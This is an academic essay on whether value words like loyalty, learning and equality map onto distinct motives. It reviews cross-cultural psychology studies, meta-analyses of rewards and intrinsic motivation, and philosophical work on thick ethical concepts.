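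In the first study, 99 Americans and 110 Colombians listed characteristics of loyal people. The Colombians answered in Spanish, where the word for loyalty is *lealtad*. The researchers grouped similar answers and dropped those that only one person had given, which left 81 American features and 71 Colombian ones. They counted 53 features as shared and 54 as unique to one country, for a similarity index of 0.98 (53/54). This means that about half of the features were shared, not 98% of them.

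New groups of 198 Americans and 181 Colombians then rated how well each feature on their own country's list indicates loyalty. The scale ran from 1 (not a good indicator) through 4 (unsure) to 7 (an extremely good indicator). The table shows the five highest-rated features in each country and the share of people in the first study who listed each one.

| United States | Rating | Listed by | Colombia | Rating | Listed by |
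|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not betraying you | 6.55 | 4% | Faithfulness | 6.49 | 33% |
| Having your back | 6.51 | 3% | Trustworthiness | 6.41 | 53% |
| Being there for you | 6.45 | 27% | Honesty | 6.34 | 63% |
| Not cheating on a romantic partner | 6.40 | 2% | Sincerity | 6.34 | 37% |
| Willing to defend you | 6.37 | 10% | Being respectful | 6.24 | 38% |

The features that Americans rated highest describe how someone treats a particular person, while those that Colombians rated highest are mostly general good qualities. The two tasks also gave different results, especially in the United States. Americans most often listed trustworthiness (43%) and honesty (42%), but hardly any mentioned betrayal until the researchers asked about it.

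Nobody in either country listed patriotism. The researchers added it to the rating task because it is so prominent in moral foundations theory. Americans rated it 3.18, which makes it a poor indicator of loyalty. The article gives the Colombian rating as 4.05, close to "unsure". The supplementary file by Murray and Carmona gives 4.32, with a confidence interval from 4.05 to 4.60, so the article probably reports the lower end of the interval by mistake. Either figure is low for a supposedly central virtue, since Colombians rated nearly everything else on their list higher. Willingness to make sacrifices, the theory's other key virtue, was rated higher, at 5.47 in the United States and 4.92 in Colombia.

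Murray and colleagues conclude that people think of loyalty in terms of personal relationships more than groups. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling participants to think about loyal people they knew. Politics may also have influenced how Americans rated patriotism. About two thirds of the Americans in the first study leaned left, and the researchers suggest that Americans may associate patriotism with the far right. For Colombia, they suggest that regional identities and distrust of national institutions could make people unlikely to think of loyalty as something owed to the country. These participants still did not treat patriotism as a typical feature of loyalty, but a sample of soldiers might well have answered differently.

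### Five factors are not five motives

The researchers also looked for factors in the ratings, and in each country most methods suggested five. In the United States, "having your back", "not betraying you" and "standing by you" belonged to a factor the researchers named interpersonal commitment. Obedience and patriotism formed another. In Colombia, honesty, trustworthiness and being ethical went together, while keeping secrets and defending someone belonged to a separate factor. When 154 new participants in each country rated a combined list of 103 features, the analysis suggested five factors for the Americans and three for the Colombians.

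Participants rated how well each feature indicates that somebody is loyal, so a factor groups features that people consider similarly good or bad evidence of loyalty. For example, an American who regards obedience as a good sign of loyalty also tends to regard patriotism as one. These results do not show that loyalty consists of several motives, because the ratings do not show why that American stands by a friend, or whether they do.

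The factors help show how the meaning of "loyalty" differs between the two countries. On the combined list, Colombians gave general moral qualities an average rating of 5.25, against 4.20 among Americans. The two groups hardly differed on features related to personal trust, which averaged 6.01 and 5.86. In a later study, students at one university in each country sorted words by whether they were related to loyalty. The odds that a Colombian would accept a general moral quality as related were 3.7 times the odds for an American. A Colombian and an American who both rate loyalty 6 may therefore be rating partly different things, apart from any difference in their motives.

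To test whether Colombians bring general morality into every value word, the researchers repeated the listing and rating tasks for honesty. The two countries shared 43 features and differed on 57, for an index of 0.75, although the most typical features overlapped about as much as they had for loyalty. Americans rated "being ethical" a good indicator of honesty (5.59), but it was not on their loyalty list. In Colombia it was typical of both. The researchers infer that the countries differ over loyalty in particular, not over morality as a whole.

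The comparison shows that Americans connect at least one value word with being ethical in general. It is less convincing about Colombians, who may still use moral words more broadly than Americans do. By the researchers' criteria, 23 features were typical of honesty in Colombia and only seven in the United States. The Colombian features included respect, responsibility and loyalty itself, which a third of the participants had listed. Colombians may also give higher ratings in general. They rated only one feature of loyalty, religiosity, as an unclear indicator, whereas Americans rated 23 out of 80 as unclear or poor. The similar ratings for personal trust count against this explanation, but not decisively, because they were close to the top of the scale. Comparing several more value words would help settle the matter.

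### From associations to motives

The studies provide good evidence about what people in these samples think loyalty looks like. Their evidence about motives is indirect, because most of the highly rated features are acts or habits. If an American participant knew only that a man has his colleagues' backs, defends them and keeps their secrets, the participant would probably call him very loyal without knowing why he does these things.

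A few features name feelings. Among Americans, 31% listed caring and 20% listed loving, but other Americans rated these only 4.91 and 4.80 as indicators of loyalty, well below "standing by you" at 6.36. In Colombia, 26% listed *cariño* (affection or caring), which received a rating of 5.05. These results fit Kleinig's view that feeling often accompanies loyalty but conduct is the better test of it. They don't refute Keller, because affection could be necessary for loyalty and still be weak evidence of it, since people also love friends they let down.

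Neither country's list includes fear of exclusion or any similar motive, but this does not show that fear is rare among people who behave loyally. Participants were describing loyal people, and few would think of fear as a characteristic of someone loyal. The researchers also dropped features that only one participant gave and that fitted no larger group, so a single mention of fear would not have appeared in the results.

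To tell the motives apart, a researcher would have to see what people do when one motive no longer gives them a reason to act. Kleinig discusses two tests of loyalty, which are whether a person turns down a rival's offer and how much they will bear for the one they are loyal to. The second mostly measures how strong a motive is. Ruth and Karim might both get up at two in the morning to collect someone whose car has broken down. Making the trip harder would show which of them gives up first, but not why either of them went.

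Choices made in secret are more informative. Suppose Karim learns that a colleague who is away on leave will be blamed for a mistake she did not make. He can correct the record with an anonymous note, and nobody will know whether he wrote it or even that he could have. Affection for his colleague gives him a reason to write the note, but fear of exclusion does not. The table shows what to expect in this and two other situations from people who each have only one motive.

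| Situation | Affection | Fear of exclusion | Duty to keep a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would know if they failed to help | helps | does not help | helps |
| Another group offers them a secure place | stays | leaves | stays |
| The friend releases them from their promise | helps | depends on what others expect | does not help |

No single row separates all three motives. Secrecy and the offer of a new group both separate fear from the other two, and only release from the promise separates affection from duty. Real people are also harder to classify because they often have several motives at once. If Karim writes the note, he must have had some reason other than fear of exclusion, but he may still be afraid of his colleagues on other days. If he doesn't write it, he may have been afraid all along, or he may have been fond of her but too busy. A researcher would need to observe him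 in several situations of each kind, and in the secret ones Karim would have to believe nobody was watching.

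## Is learning one motive or several?

Teresa is a first-year pharmacy student who says she values learning. She may find it interesting to know how drugs work, or an unanswered question may bother her until she looks it up. She may want to become a good pharmacist, get high marks, impress her friends or find a secure job. Her parents borrowed money for her fees, so she may feel she owes it to them to study. Any of these seven motives could lead her to open a textbook this evening.

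The loyalty studies were about what loyal people are like. Psychologists who study learning have asked people more directly why they learn, and have drawn three main distinctions.

### Enjoying new knowledge and disliking a gap

Psychologists call the desire for knowledge epistemic curiosity, and many divide it into two types. Interest-type curiosity is the desire to learn something new for the pleasure of it. Deprivation-type curiosity is the desire to fill a particular gap in one's knowledge, which feels unpleasant until the gap is filled. *Curiosity in younger and older adults* lists the ten statements in a questionnaire that covers both types and asks people how often each statement applies to them. One interest statement is "I enjoy learning about subjects that are unfamiliar to me", and one deprivation statement is "I feel frustrated when I can't figure out the solution to a problem".

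If Teresa learns out of interest, she will happily sit in on a lecture about something she has never heard of. If she is instead bothered by gaps in her knowledge, she may skip the lecture but stay up until one in the morning over a dosage calculation she can't get right, then forget about it as soon as she solves it.

*Validity of the Interest-and Deprivation-Type Epistemic Curiosity Model in Germany* reports that a two-factor model fit the answers to these items better than competing models did in two samples of 395 and 191 people. But the types are not pure motives. Someone who simply enjoys puzzles could agree with the deprivation item about working hard on problems that have no immediate relevance. Deprivation may also combine several motives. In *The Measurement of Curiosity As a Feeling of Deprivation*, Litman and Jimerson (2004) gave 321 people 27 statements about the feeling and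 found three factors, one of which was a need to feel competent. Teresa may hate an unsolved problem because she wants the answer or because it makes her feel stupid.

### Mastery and performance goals

Educational psychologists also distinguish two kinds of achievement goal. In *The relationship between achievement goals and scholastic achievement in dental students*, mastery goals are about understanding a task and getting better at it, while performance goals are about being smarter or more capable than others. Students can pursue either kind by trying to succeed or by trying not to fail, which makes four combinations. The sample items below come from *Parenting Styles and Adolescents' School Adjustment*.

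| | Trying to succeed | Trying not to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | "I want to learn as much as possible from this class" | "I worry that I may not learn all that I possibly could" |
| Performance | "It is important for me to do better than other students" | "I just want to avoid doing poorly in this class" |

These items separate Teresa's wish to be good at pharmacy from her wish to impress her friends, but they are less useful for identifying why she wants to be good at it. If she agrees that she wants to learn as much as possible, she has said little more than that she values learning. Her reason could still be the job or her parents.

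Students can also have both kinds of goal at once. *The relationship between university students' goal orientation and academic achievement* measured goals on four scales, each running from 3 to 21 with a midpoint of 12. The students averaged 16.6 for trying to master the material and 14.1 for trying to outperform others, and they also averaged above the midpoint on both avoidance scales. Many of them probably had several of these goals at the same time.

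### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

The broadest of the three distinctions comes from self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. Intrinsic motivation means doing something for the satisfaction and enjoyment of the activity itself, and extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate outcome. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) traces the idea to behaviourists' trouble explaining play and exploration, which seemed to occur without the outside rewards they used to explain behaviour.

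The Academic Motivation Scale, a questionnaire based on the theory, asks students why they go to college. An intrinsic answer is "Because I experience pleasure and satisfaction while learning new things". An extrinsic one is "In order to have a better salary later on".

Teresa's interest in drugs is intrinsic, and her wish for a secure job is extrinsic. Duty to her parents also counts as extrinsic, because repaying them is separate from studying. The theory further divides extrinsic motives by how far people have made them their own. Teresa might study because she would feel guilty if she didn't, or because she sincerely believes that children should repay their parents.

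Some of her other motives are harder to place. Relief at closing a gap comes from learning itself rather than from a separate outcome, but the frustration beforehand is hardly enjoyment. Marks can be a separate outcome, but Bardach and Murayama (2025) point out in *The role of rewards in motivation* that learners sometimes use grades to judge their own progress, which can be rewarding in itself. They also describe a student who enjoys programming and intends to make a lot of money from it, and they think it is very difficult to isolate purely intrinsic or extrinsic motivation in such cases.

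### What people do when the reward stops

An experiment can separate some of these motives by offering a reward and then taking it away. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a classic example in 1973. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens and assigned them at random to three groups. Before the children drew pictures for an adult, the adult promised one group a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. The second group received the same certificate as a surprise, and the third received nothing.

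One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out in the classroom and recorded how long the children drew when nobody was offering a reward.

| Group | Children | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Promised a certificate | 18 | 8.6% |
| Given a certificate as a surprise | 18 | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 15 | 16.7% |

The children who had drawn for a promised reward spent about half as much time drawing as the others. Receiving a certificate cannot explain this, because a surprise certificate had no such effect. Lepper and colleagues thought a promised reward leads people to attribute their behaviour to the reward rather than to their own interest. Self-determination theorists think people experience such rewards as controlling. Bardach and Murayama mention a third explanation, that an activity seems disappointing without a reward that used to come with it.

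Psychologists then argued for decades over how general the effect is. Much of the argument was about meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled about 100 experiments and concluded that rewards reduce intrinsic motivation only under a narrow set of easily avoided conditions. They defended this view against several critics in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996).

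Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, pooled 128 studies and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured effects as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread). When people were rewarded just for taking part, *d* was −0.40 for how much they later chose to continue the activity, so about two thirds of unrewarded people continued it more than the average rewarded person did. For rewards that depended on good performance, *d* was −0.28. Positive feedback, by contrast, increased intrinsic motivation.

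Cameron and colleagues responded with another meta-analysis in 2001 and found that rewards for good performance either increased intrinsic motivation or made no difference. The disagreement was partly about dull tasks. Cameron's group included them and found that rewards could make people more willing to do them, but Deci's group objected that rewards can't reduce people's interest in a task that never interested them.

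The newest of these meta-analyses mostly supports Deci's side, but only for behaviour. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) pooled 142 laboratory experiments. As with the children's certificates, expected rewards reduced how much of the task people later chose to do (*d* = −0.41), and unexpected ones had almost no effect (−0.04). When people reported how interesting they found the task, most of the effects were weak or absent. Rewards for good performance reduced later activity (−0.24) but slightly increased reported interest (+0.11).

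The two measures are supposed to capture the same motive, so a researcher who used only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The behavioural measure can mislead because people may stop due to the contrast with earlier rewards, even if they still find the task interesting. But it can show differences that do not appear while the reward lasts. During that time, a child who draws for a certificate produces drawings just as a child who draws for fun does, and students read whether they want marks or are curious.

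A researcher could apply the same test to Teresa by seeing whether she keeps reading about drugs after her last exam. If she does, she is no longer reading for marks, but she could be reading out of curiosity or because she wants to be a good pharmacist, so the test separates only some of the motives. It also shares a problem with the proposed tests of loyalty, which is that a change in someone's circumstances can alter their motives as well as reveal them. Years of exams, for example, may have worn down an interest Teresa had at 18.

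Bardach and Murayama suggest that rewards can get an unmotivated student started, after which learning becomes its own reward. As she learns more, she notices more gaps in her knowledge, the subject seems more important, and further learning gets easier. They call for more research on whether motives change in this way. If they do, Teresa could say that she valued learning in both her first and final years, even if she meant at first that she wanted good marks and later that she was curious.

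### Teresa's goals as a network

Her motives can also depend on one another. *A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) describes motivation as a network of goals and the means of reaching them. One activity can serve several goals (multifinality), and several activities can serve one goal (equifinality). People pursue the abstract goals at the top of the network through more specific goals and activities. *Post-gaming return to reality* (2026) applies this to video games, which some people play to escape unpleasant thoughts about themselves and so protect their self-esteem.

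Suppose Teresa reads in the evenings and works weekend shifts in a pharmacy. Part of her network might look like this, with each arrow meaning "helps her towards":

- evening reading → satisfying her curiosity
- evening reading → good marks → a secure job → repaying her parents
- evening reading → becoming a good pharmacist → a secure job
- weekend shifts → becoming a good pharmacist
- weekend shifts → repaying her parents

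Reading serves several goals for Teresa, and both her reading and her shifts help her to repay her parents. If the university abolished marks, she would lose one reason to read and keep the others. If an uncle paid off the loan, a secure job would matter less to her, and she might give up the shifts before the reading. Another student, who read only for marks and wanted them only to get a job, would stop reading as soon as an employer made him a firm offer. Both students could truthfully say that they valued learning, although it is partly a goal in itself for Teresa and only a means for him.

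The connections also vary in strength. *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) describes a "dilution effect", in which people think an activity serves any one goal less well if it also serves others. In one experiment, people listed things they could accomplish in a library. They rated going there as more useful if they also had to list two things they could not accomplish there.

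Schumpe and colleagues argue that what people suffer or give up for a goal can have a similar effect. Among 96 people with tattoos, those who remembered more pain also tended to think the tattoo had done more for their goal in getting it, with a correlation of 0.42. If Teresa gives up evenings with friends to read, she may come to think reading is more effective than she otherwise would. Her sacrifice would then be an uncertain guide to how much she originally wanted to learn.

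### Where surveys put learning

Schwartz's word survey has no item for learning, and the words related to it count towards different value types. "Curious" counts towards self-direction, "wisdom" towards universalism, and "capable" towards achievement, which is on the opposing side of the value circle. "Intelligent" is one of the words left out of the scores. Someone who rates all these words highly will score higher on three value types, and the researcher will not be able to tell that learning was the common theme.

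Placing learning under more than one type is reasonable if the types are meant to represent motives. A person who wants to explore and a person who wants to succeed have different aims, even if both spend the evening studying. The drawback is that researchers have to decide which type applies each time learning comes up.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) studies whether AI models act on the values they state. For this, it labels pieces of advice with Schwartz's ten value types. Its definitions count learning as stimulation only when excitement or challenge is itself the goal, so the label depends on the reason for learning rather than on the activity.

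Suppose a friend advises Teresa to stay on her course. Applied to different versions of this advice, the definitions give roughly the following labels.

| Reason for staying | Label |
|---|---|
| The course is exciting | stimulation |
| She enjoys it | hedonism |
| She will master the subject | achievement |
| People will see how capable she is | achievement |
| She will have a secure job | security |
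| Her parents expect it | conformity |
| Her parents will need her support | benevolence |
| She wants to know how drugs work | none that clearly fits |

The rule works well for most of her motives, but achievement covers both mastery and looking capable, which educational psychologists have worked hard to separate. Curiosity has no obvious place. Schwartz counts "curious" as self-direction, but Rakshit and colleagues apply that label only to advice that emphasises independence or personal judgement. They also tell the labelling model to leave a value out when in doubt, so learning for its own sake could easily go unrecorded.

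### When one word is enough

Some researchers doubt that such fine distinctions are worth making. Mussel (2010), in *Epistemic curiosity and related constructs*, compared epistemic curiosity with similar traits that other psychologists had studied under other names. He found little evidence that they were distinct, and a single factor accounted for them reasonably well. Treating them as separate because their names differ would then be a jangle fallacy. Even the two types of curiosity can be hard to tell apart. *Uncertain world* cites a study of parents' reports on children aged three to eight in which the types correlated at 0.84. In the new sample the correlation was only 0.47, but the researchers still combined the two into one score.

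A combined score can work well when the motives it combines are strongly correlated. If two motives vary equally between people and correlate at *r*, the correlation between their total and either one is √((1 + *r*)/2). With *r* at 0.84 this is 0.96, so the total is almost as good as a separate measure of each. With *r* at 0.47 it is 0.86, and with unrelated motives it falls to 0.71. A broad word like "learning" could work the same way. If students who are curious also tend to want mastery and good marks, their rating of "learning" may predict how much they study without identifying anyone's motive. However, these studies used curiosity scales, and parents may give similar answers about both types because they cannot see the difference from outside.

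Motives that usually occur together can also have separate effects. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a meta-analysis covering 40 years of research, found that each helps predict how well people perform. A university may need only the broad rating to tell which applicants will work hard under its present system, but if it plans to abolish marks, it needs to know how many of its students study for the marks.

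## Do people who share a value word have the same acts in mind?

Two people can share a value word and a motive and still disagree about what to do. Suppose Ruth and her sister have a friend whose husband is having an affair. Ruth thinks loyalty means telling the friend, but her sister thinks it means staying out of it. Both might rate loyalty 6 out of 7, and both would be acting from affection for the friend.

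An instantiation is a concrete act or situation that someone takes as an example of an abstract value. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) explains the psychologist Gregory Maio's view that people represent values at three levels. The first level is the whole system of values, which support or oppose one another as on Schwartz's circle. The second consists of single abstract values, such as loyalty, and their importance to the person. Instantiations belong to the third, which consists of the situations, issues and acts that the person connects with each value. Survey ratings record the second level, and researchers infer the first from correlations between the ratings. The ratings leave out the third level, which is where Ruth and her sister differ.

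### Typical and untypical examples

Some members of a category come to mind more easily than others. When asked to name a bird, people usually think of a robin before a penguin. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) tested whether some examples of a value also come to mind more easily than others, and whether this affects how people behave.

In the first experiment, 90 psychology students at Cardiff University spent seven minutes writing down reasons. One group explained why equality matters when choosing between a man and a woman for a senior job. A second group explained why it matters when choosing between a right-handed and a left-handed person, and a third explained why they liked their favourite drink. Twenty other students had rated sex discrimination as more typical than handedness discrimination, though nearly all of them considered both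 highly unacceptable.

Everyone then rated the importance of equality. In what they believed was a separate study, they were randomly assigned to a red or blue team and divided points between members of the two teams. Favouring their own team would earn them extra points in a later quiz. Favouritism scores ranged from 0 (equal treatment) to 72 (the maximum). In two further experiments, people read a short story about a job interview instead of writing down reasons. The table shows the average favouritism in each group.

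| Experiment | Typical example | Untypical example | No example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (90 people) | 34 (women) | 54 (left-handers) | 55 |
| 2 (60 people) | 13 (women) | 30 (left-handers) | 43 |
| 3 (60 people) | 27 (a Black applicant) | 52 (an applicant with an eye patch) | 53 |

People who had thought about a typical example treated the teams more equally, even though the teams had nothing to do with sex or race. But they did not rate equality as noticeably more important. In the first experiment, the three groups' average ratings were 5.8, 5.6 and 5.5, so a survey would not have detected the difference in their behaviour. After a fourth experiment, Maio and colleagues concluded that typical examples affect how readily people apply a value to a new situation. The true effect may be smaller, because each group in the table had only about 20 or 30 people and other researchers have failed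 to replicate many experiments from this period on how a passing thought affects behaviour.

How typical an act is of a value may also affect how well ratings of that value predict the act. *Human values and value instantiations* (Hanel, 2016) describes a study in Israel in which Bardi and Schwartz asked people to suggest acts that express each value type. Value ratings predicted these acts better than they had predicted acts that researchers in other studies chose on theoretical grounds. When two researchers used the Israeli list in Canada, the correlations were somewhat lower, possibly because some of the acts were less typical there, though the samples may have differed in other ways.

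### What people list when asked for examples

Hanel and colleagues questioned 630 people, mostly students, at universities in north-east Brazil, south-west India and Wales to find out which examples of values they had in mind. They chose 23 values from Schwartz's survey, including loyalty, honesty and freedom, and gave each participant four. Participants described situations in which each value was important, who was involved and what those people did. Each value had between 23 and 44 participants in each country.

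The researchers then looked for examples that at least half of a country's participants had given for a value. They found seven in Brazil, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India. These examples covered only 11 of the 23 values. Brazilian and British participants both associated pleasure with spending time with friends and with family, but no other example reached half in both countries. No example of loyalty reached half in any of the three countries.

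People in the same country therefore often thought of different situations for the same value. Differences between countries were mostly smaller than those within them, and only two reached 50 percentage points. Putting rubbish in a bin was given as an example of protecting the environment by 62% of Brazilians and 3% of Indians, and art as an example of creativity by 57% of Britons and 6% of Indians. Many of the smaller differences reflected local conditions. Brazilians mentioned electric fences for family security and competitive entrance exams for success, while Indians mentioned caste for equality.

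The Indian results are hard to interpret because the participants answered in English, which was not the first language of most of them, and the researchers struggled to understand some answers. The lack of common examples in India may therefore have more to do with language than with values. Both large differences between countries also involve India, so they depend on the weakest data in the study.

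The method probably exaggerates disagreement in the other two countries as well, because people tend to leave out examples they think are obvious. British participants did not mention women or Black people in connection with equality, although earlier research found that Britons often use these groups as examples. Most Americans in the loyalty study may have left out betrayal for the same reason.

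### Matching acts to values

In their second study, Hanel and colleagues reversed the task. They gave 427 Brazilian and 250 British students six examples of each of the 23 values, mostly taken from the first study, and asked which value most promotes each example. There were 138 examples in all, though the British version had one fewer. They left India out because of the quality of the earlier answers. Participants chose from the original value, five other values picked at random, and "don't know". The researchers counted an example as correctly matched if significantly more people chose the original value than any other answer.

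Brazilians correctly matched 94 of 138 examples (68%) and Britons 110 of 137 (80%). Both groups correctly matched all six examples of loyalty. People could often match examples that few people in their own country had listed. For instance, Britons had seldom mentioned saving water as a way to protect the environment, but they recognised it as one.

For five examples, the countries differed by at least 50 percentage points over which value to choose.

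| Example | Value chosen | Brazil | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling | pleasure | 84% | 25% |
| | freedom | 13% | 75% |
| Living your own life and not following the crowd | self-discipline | 84% | 13% |
| | freedom | 1% | 83% |
| Maintaining a good work–life balance | success | 73% | 12% |
| | a varied life | 6% | 79% |
| Customer service | social justice | 61% | 7% |
| | helpfulness | 21% | 83% |
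| Being able to buy organic food | wealth | 6% | 61% |

The disagreement about travelling is easy to understand, since a trip can be both enjoyable and liberating. The disagreement about living your own life is more surprising, because freedom and self-discipline belong to conflicting parts of Schwartz's circle. The Brazilians may have a different idea of freedom, or they may have read the question differently. Participants were asked which value promotes the act, and someone could reasonably think that resisting the crowd takes self-discipline even if the goal is freedom.

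Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in different countries share the abstract meanings of values and differ mainly in the examples that come to mind. The matching results support this for most of the examples, but the answer options made the task fairly easy. If the act is keeping a friend's secret and the alternatives to loyalty are wealth, daring, creativity, wisdom and a world of beauty, almost everyone would choose loyalty, whether they use the word for good character in general or only for standing by friends. Honesty and helpfulness would have been harder to rule out. When Murray and colleagues let people accept or reject each word separately, Colombians and Americans differed over what counts as related to loyalty.

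Some results also suggest differences in meaning. In the first study, Brazilians tended to understand social power as social responsibility, and their examples of wealth often concerned a good family life. In the second, Brazilians correctly matched all three Brazilian examples of social power, while Britons matched only one. Brazilians matched none of the six examples of a varied life, and Britons matched four. Translation may be partly responsible, but if so, it also affects comparisons of how people rate the translated words.

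Brazilians also had more trouble with British examples than the researchers' analysis suggests. They matched 34 of the 46 examples that came mainly from Britain, while Britons matched 45. Hanel and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, but they appear to have compared 34 with 45 without accounting for the total of 46 in each case. The difference between the proportions, 74% and 98%, is unlikely to be due to chance. Britons did about as well as Brazilians on the Brazilian examples. People in both countries seem to share the meanings of loyalty, honesty and social justice well enough to recognise each other's examples, but this is not true of every value on the list.

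### Equality in Turkey

People may also agree on an abstract value but disagree about an important case. Hanel analysed answers from more than 56,000 people in 31 countries in the European Social Survey. One portrait in the survey describes someone who thinks people should be treated equally and have equal opportunities. Respondents rated their similarity to that person from 1 (most similar) to 6 (least similar). The average was almost the same in Turkey (2.06) as elsewhere (2.10).

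The survey also asked whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. On a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly), the average was 2.20 in Turkey and 3.61 in the other countries. Turkish respondents who valued equality more were slightly more likely to agree, with a correlation of 0.13. In the other countries the correlation was −0.06.

Hanel takes this as a sign that many people in Turkey do not connect equality with treating men and women equally, or have a different idea of what equal treatment involves. The small positive correlation is weak evidence for this, because a general habit of agreeing with statements could produce it. The large difference in support for giving men priority is harder to dismiss, but it does not show how people understand equality. Someone might accept that giving men priority treats women unequally and still support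 it because they care more about tradition.

Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a value motivates people to do something only if they believe that doing it expresses the value. Someone who cares about nature will be drawn to electric cars if they think these cars are good for the environment, and put off if they think the opposite. In an experiment, the researchers gave 1,724 people descriptions of choices that presented an act neutrally, as serving a value, or as working against it. People's beliefs about the act strongly affected how their values related to their attitudes and intentions, and even determined whether the relationship was positive or negative.

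In the same way, valuing loyalty more could make Ruth more likely to tell her friend about the affair and her sister less likely to do so. A researcher who had decided in advance that telling the friend was the loyal thing to do would wrongly conclude that the sister did not act on her values.

### Values that people rarely examine

Maio and Olson proposed in 1998 that values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone accepts and few people examine. Hanel and colleagues think this is why people's examples vary so much within a country. If students never discuss whether freedom is important, they have few chances to develop a shared understanding of what it involves.

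The Cardiff experiment on equality offers some support. In seven minutes, students thought of an average of 8.2 reasons for liking their favourite drink, but only 4.6 reasons why equality matters when choosing between a man and a woman, and 4.1 when choosing between a right-hander and a left-hander. The comparison is imperfect because the students had to defend equality in one hiring decision, but could give any reason for liking the drink.

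Homant (1967), in *The Meaning and Ranking of Values*, found no sign that what people mean by a value depends on how important they consider it. In the study, which Rokeach supervised at Michigan State University, students ranked Rokeach's values and then wrote down words or short phrases to show what each one meant to them. If meaning depended on ranking, a student who ranked freedom first might be thinking of democracy, while one who ranked it last might be thinking of people who do as they please. The answers of a student who ranked a value high and one who ranked it low should then have had less in common than those of two students who both ranked it low. They had slightly more in common, because students who ranked a value low gave more varied answers. The high and low groups for each value had only 11 students each, however, so the study could have missed a small shift.

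Homant also examined how much students agreed on a value's meaning, regardless of where they ranked it. For comparison, other students did the same task with everyday words such as "apple", "refrigerator" and "brother". An index of how far two people's answers overlapped averaged 0.146 for the everyday words and 0.150 for ways of behaving, such as being honest. It averaged only 0.085 for states of affairs a person might want, including equality at 0.056 and freedom at 0.045. Students agreed more closely on how good these states of affairs were than on how good the everyday things were, but less closely on what the words referred to. Rokeach's questionnaire added a short explanation to each value, which may have increased agreement, but Homant left the explanations out of this comparison.

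Homant acknowledged that the everyday words were less abstract than the value words. *CONcreTEXT norms*, a set of concreteness ratings for Italian and English words, reports that people generally agree less on the properties and associations of abstract words. The low agreement on freedom may therefore have little to do with its being a value.

More recent research has found considerable variation even for concrete words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare animals or politicians, with questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. When a question was repeated, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, but Marti and colleagues report that two people chosen at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. By grouping people who gave similar answers, they estimated that the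 population holds at least ten to thirty versions of the concept behind even a common noun. Some of this variety may not matter in practice, because two people can disagree about whether a salmon or a whale is more like a finch and still talk about finches without trouble.

One person's use of a word can vary too. *Centroid analysis*, an article on inferring concepts from people's word associations, describes a study of texts by 500 Reddit users. Word meanings differed between users, and also between topics in the same user's writing. Ruth might mean one thing by loyalty when she talks about her friend and another when she talks about her employer.

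People tend not to notice such differences. Marti and colleagues also asked participants how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers, and the participants overestimated the agreement. The study did not include value words, but people could easily make the same mistake with them. Ruth and her sister could agree for years that loyalty matters, and not discover that they expect different things from a loyal person until they have to decide what to tell their friend.

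## Could a value word ever be translated into a list of motives?

Philosophers have given several reasons to doubt that any list of motives could fully replace a value word, mostly while arguing about ethics rather than psychology. With such a list, researchers could address all this variation by asking about affection for friends, fear of exclusion and respect for promises instead of loyalty. This could work if the only problem is the word lists they use now.

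### Words that describe and judge at once

Calling a film bad judges it without saying much about what it is like, but calling a man cruel also describes him. In 1985 the English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the name "thick concepts" to ideas that both judge and describe, such as courage, treachery and brutality. "Good" and "wrong" express thin concepts, which carry little description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses selfishness as an example. Calling an act selfish normally condemns it and also says that the person put herself ahead of others, so not every bad act is selfish.

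"Disloyal" works in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* quotes the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who lists it with "selfish" and "cruel" in a rule about what not to do. "Loyal" is less clear. It is usually praise, but Keller, who defines loyalty by a partly emotional motive, can call a Nazi loyal without praising him.

The simplest account of thick words separates description from judgement. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare held roughly that a speaker who applies a thick word to something says it has certain purely descriptive qualities, and approves or disapproves of it because of them. On this account, "cruel" might mean "causes deep suffering, and I disapprove of it for that reason".

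### Could an outsider learn to use the word?

The best-known argument against this account usually goes under the name of John McDowell, who published the passage behind it in 1981. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Suppose "cruel" consists of a neutral description plus a negative attitude, and the description alone covers exactly the acts that people call cruel. Then an outsider who learned the description could tell which new acts those people would call cruel, without understanding what they have against cruelty.
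2. No outsider could do this.
3. So "cruel" does not consist of such a description plus an attitude.

Williams thought an anthropologist could learn how a community uses "chaste" without agreeing with its members, but only by grasping, at least in imagination, why they care about chastity.

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, supports the second premise by testing "causing deep suffering" as the neutral part of "cruel". Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused great pain, but they were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Changing the description to "unnecessary suffering" would exclude the surgeons, but the outsider would then have to judge what is worth suffering for.

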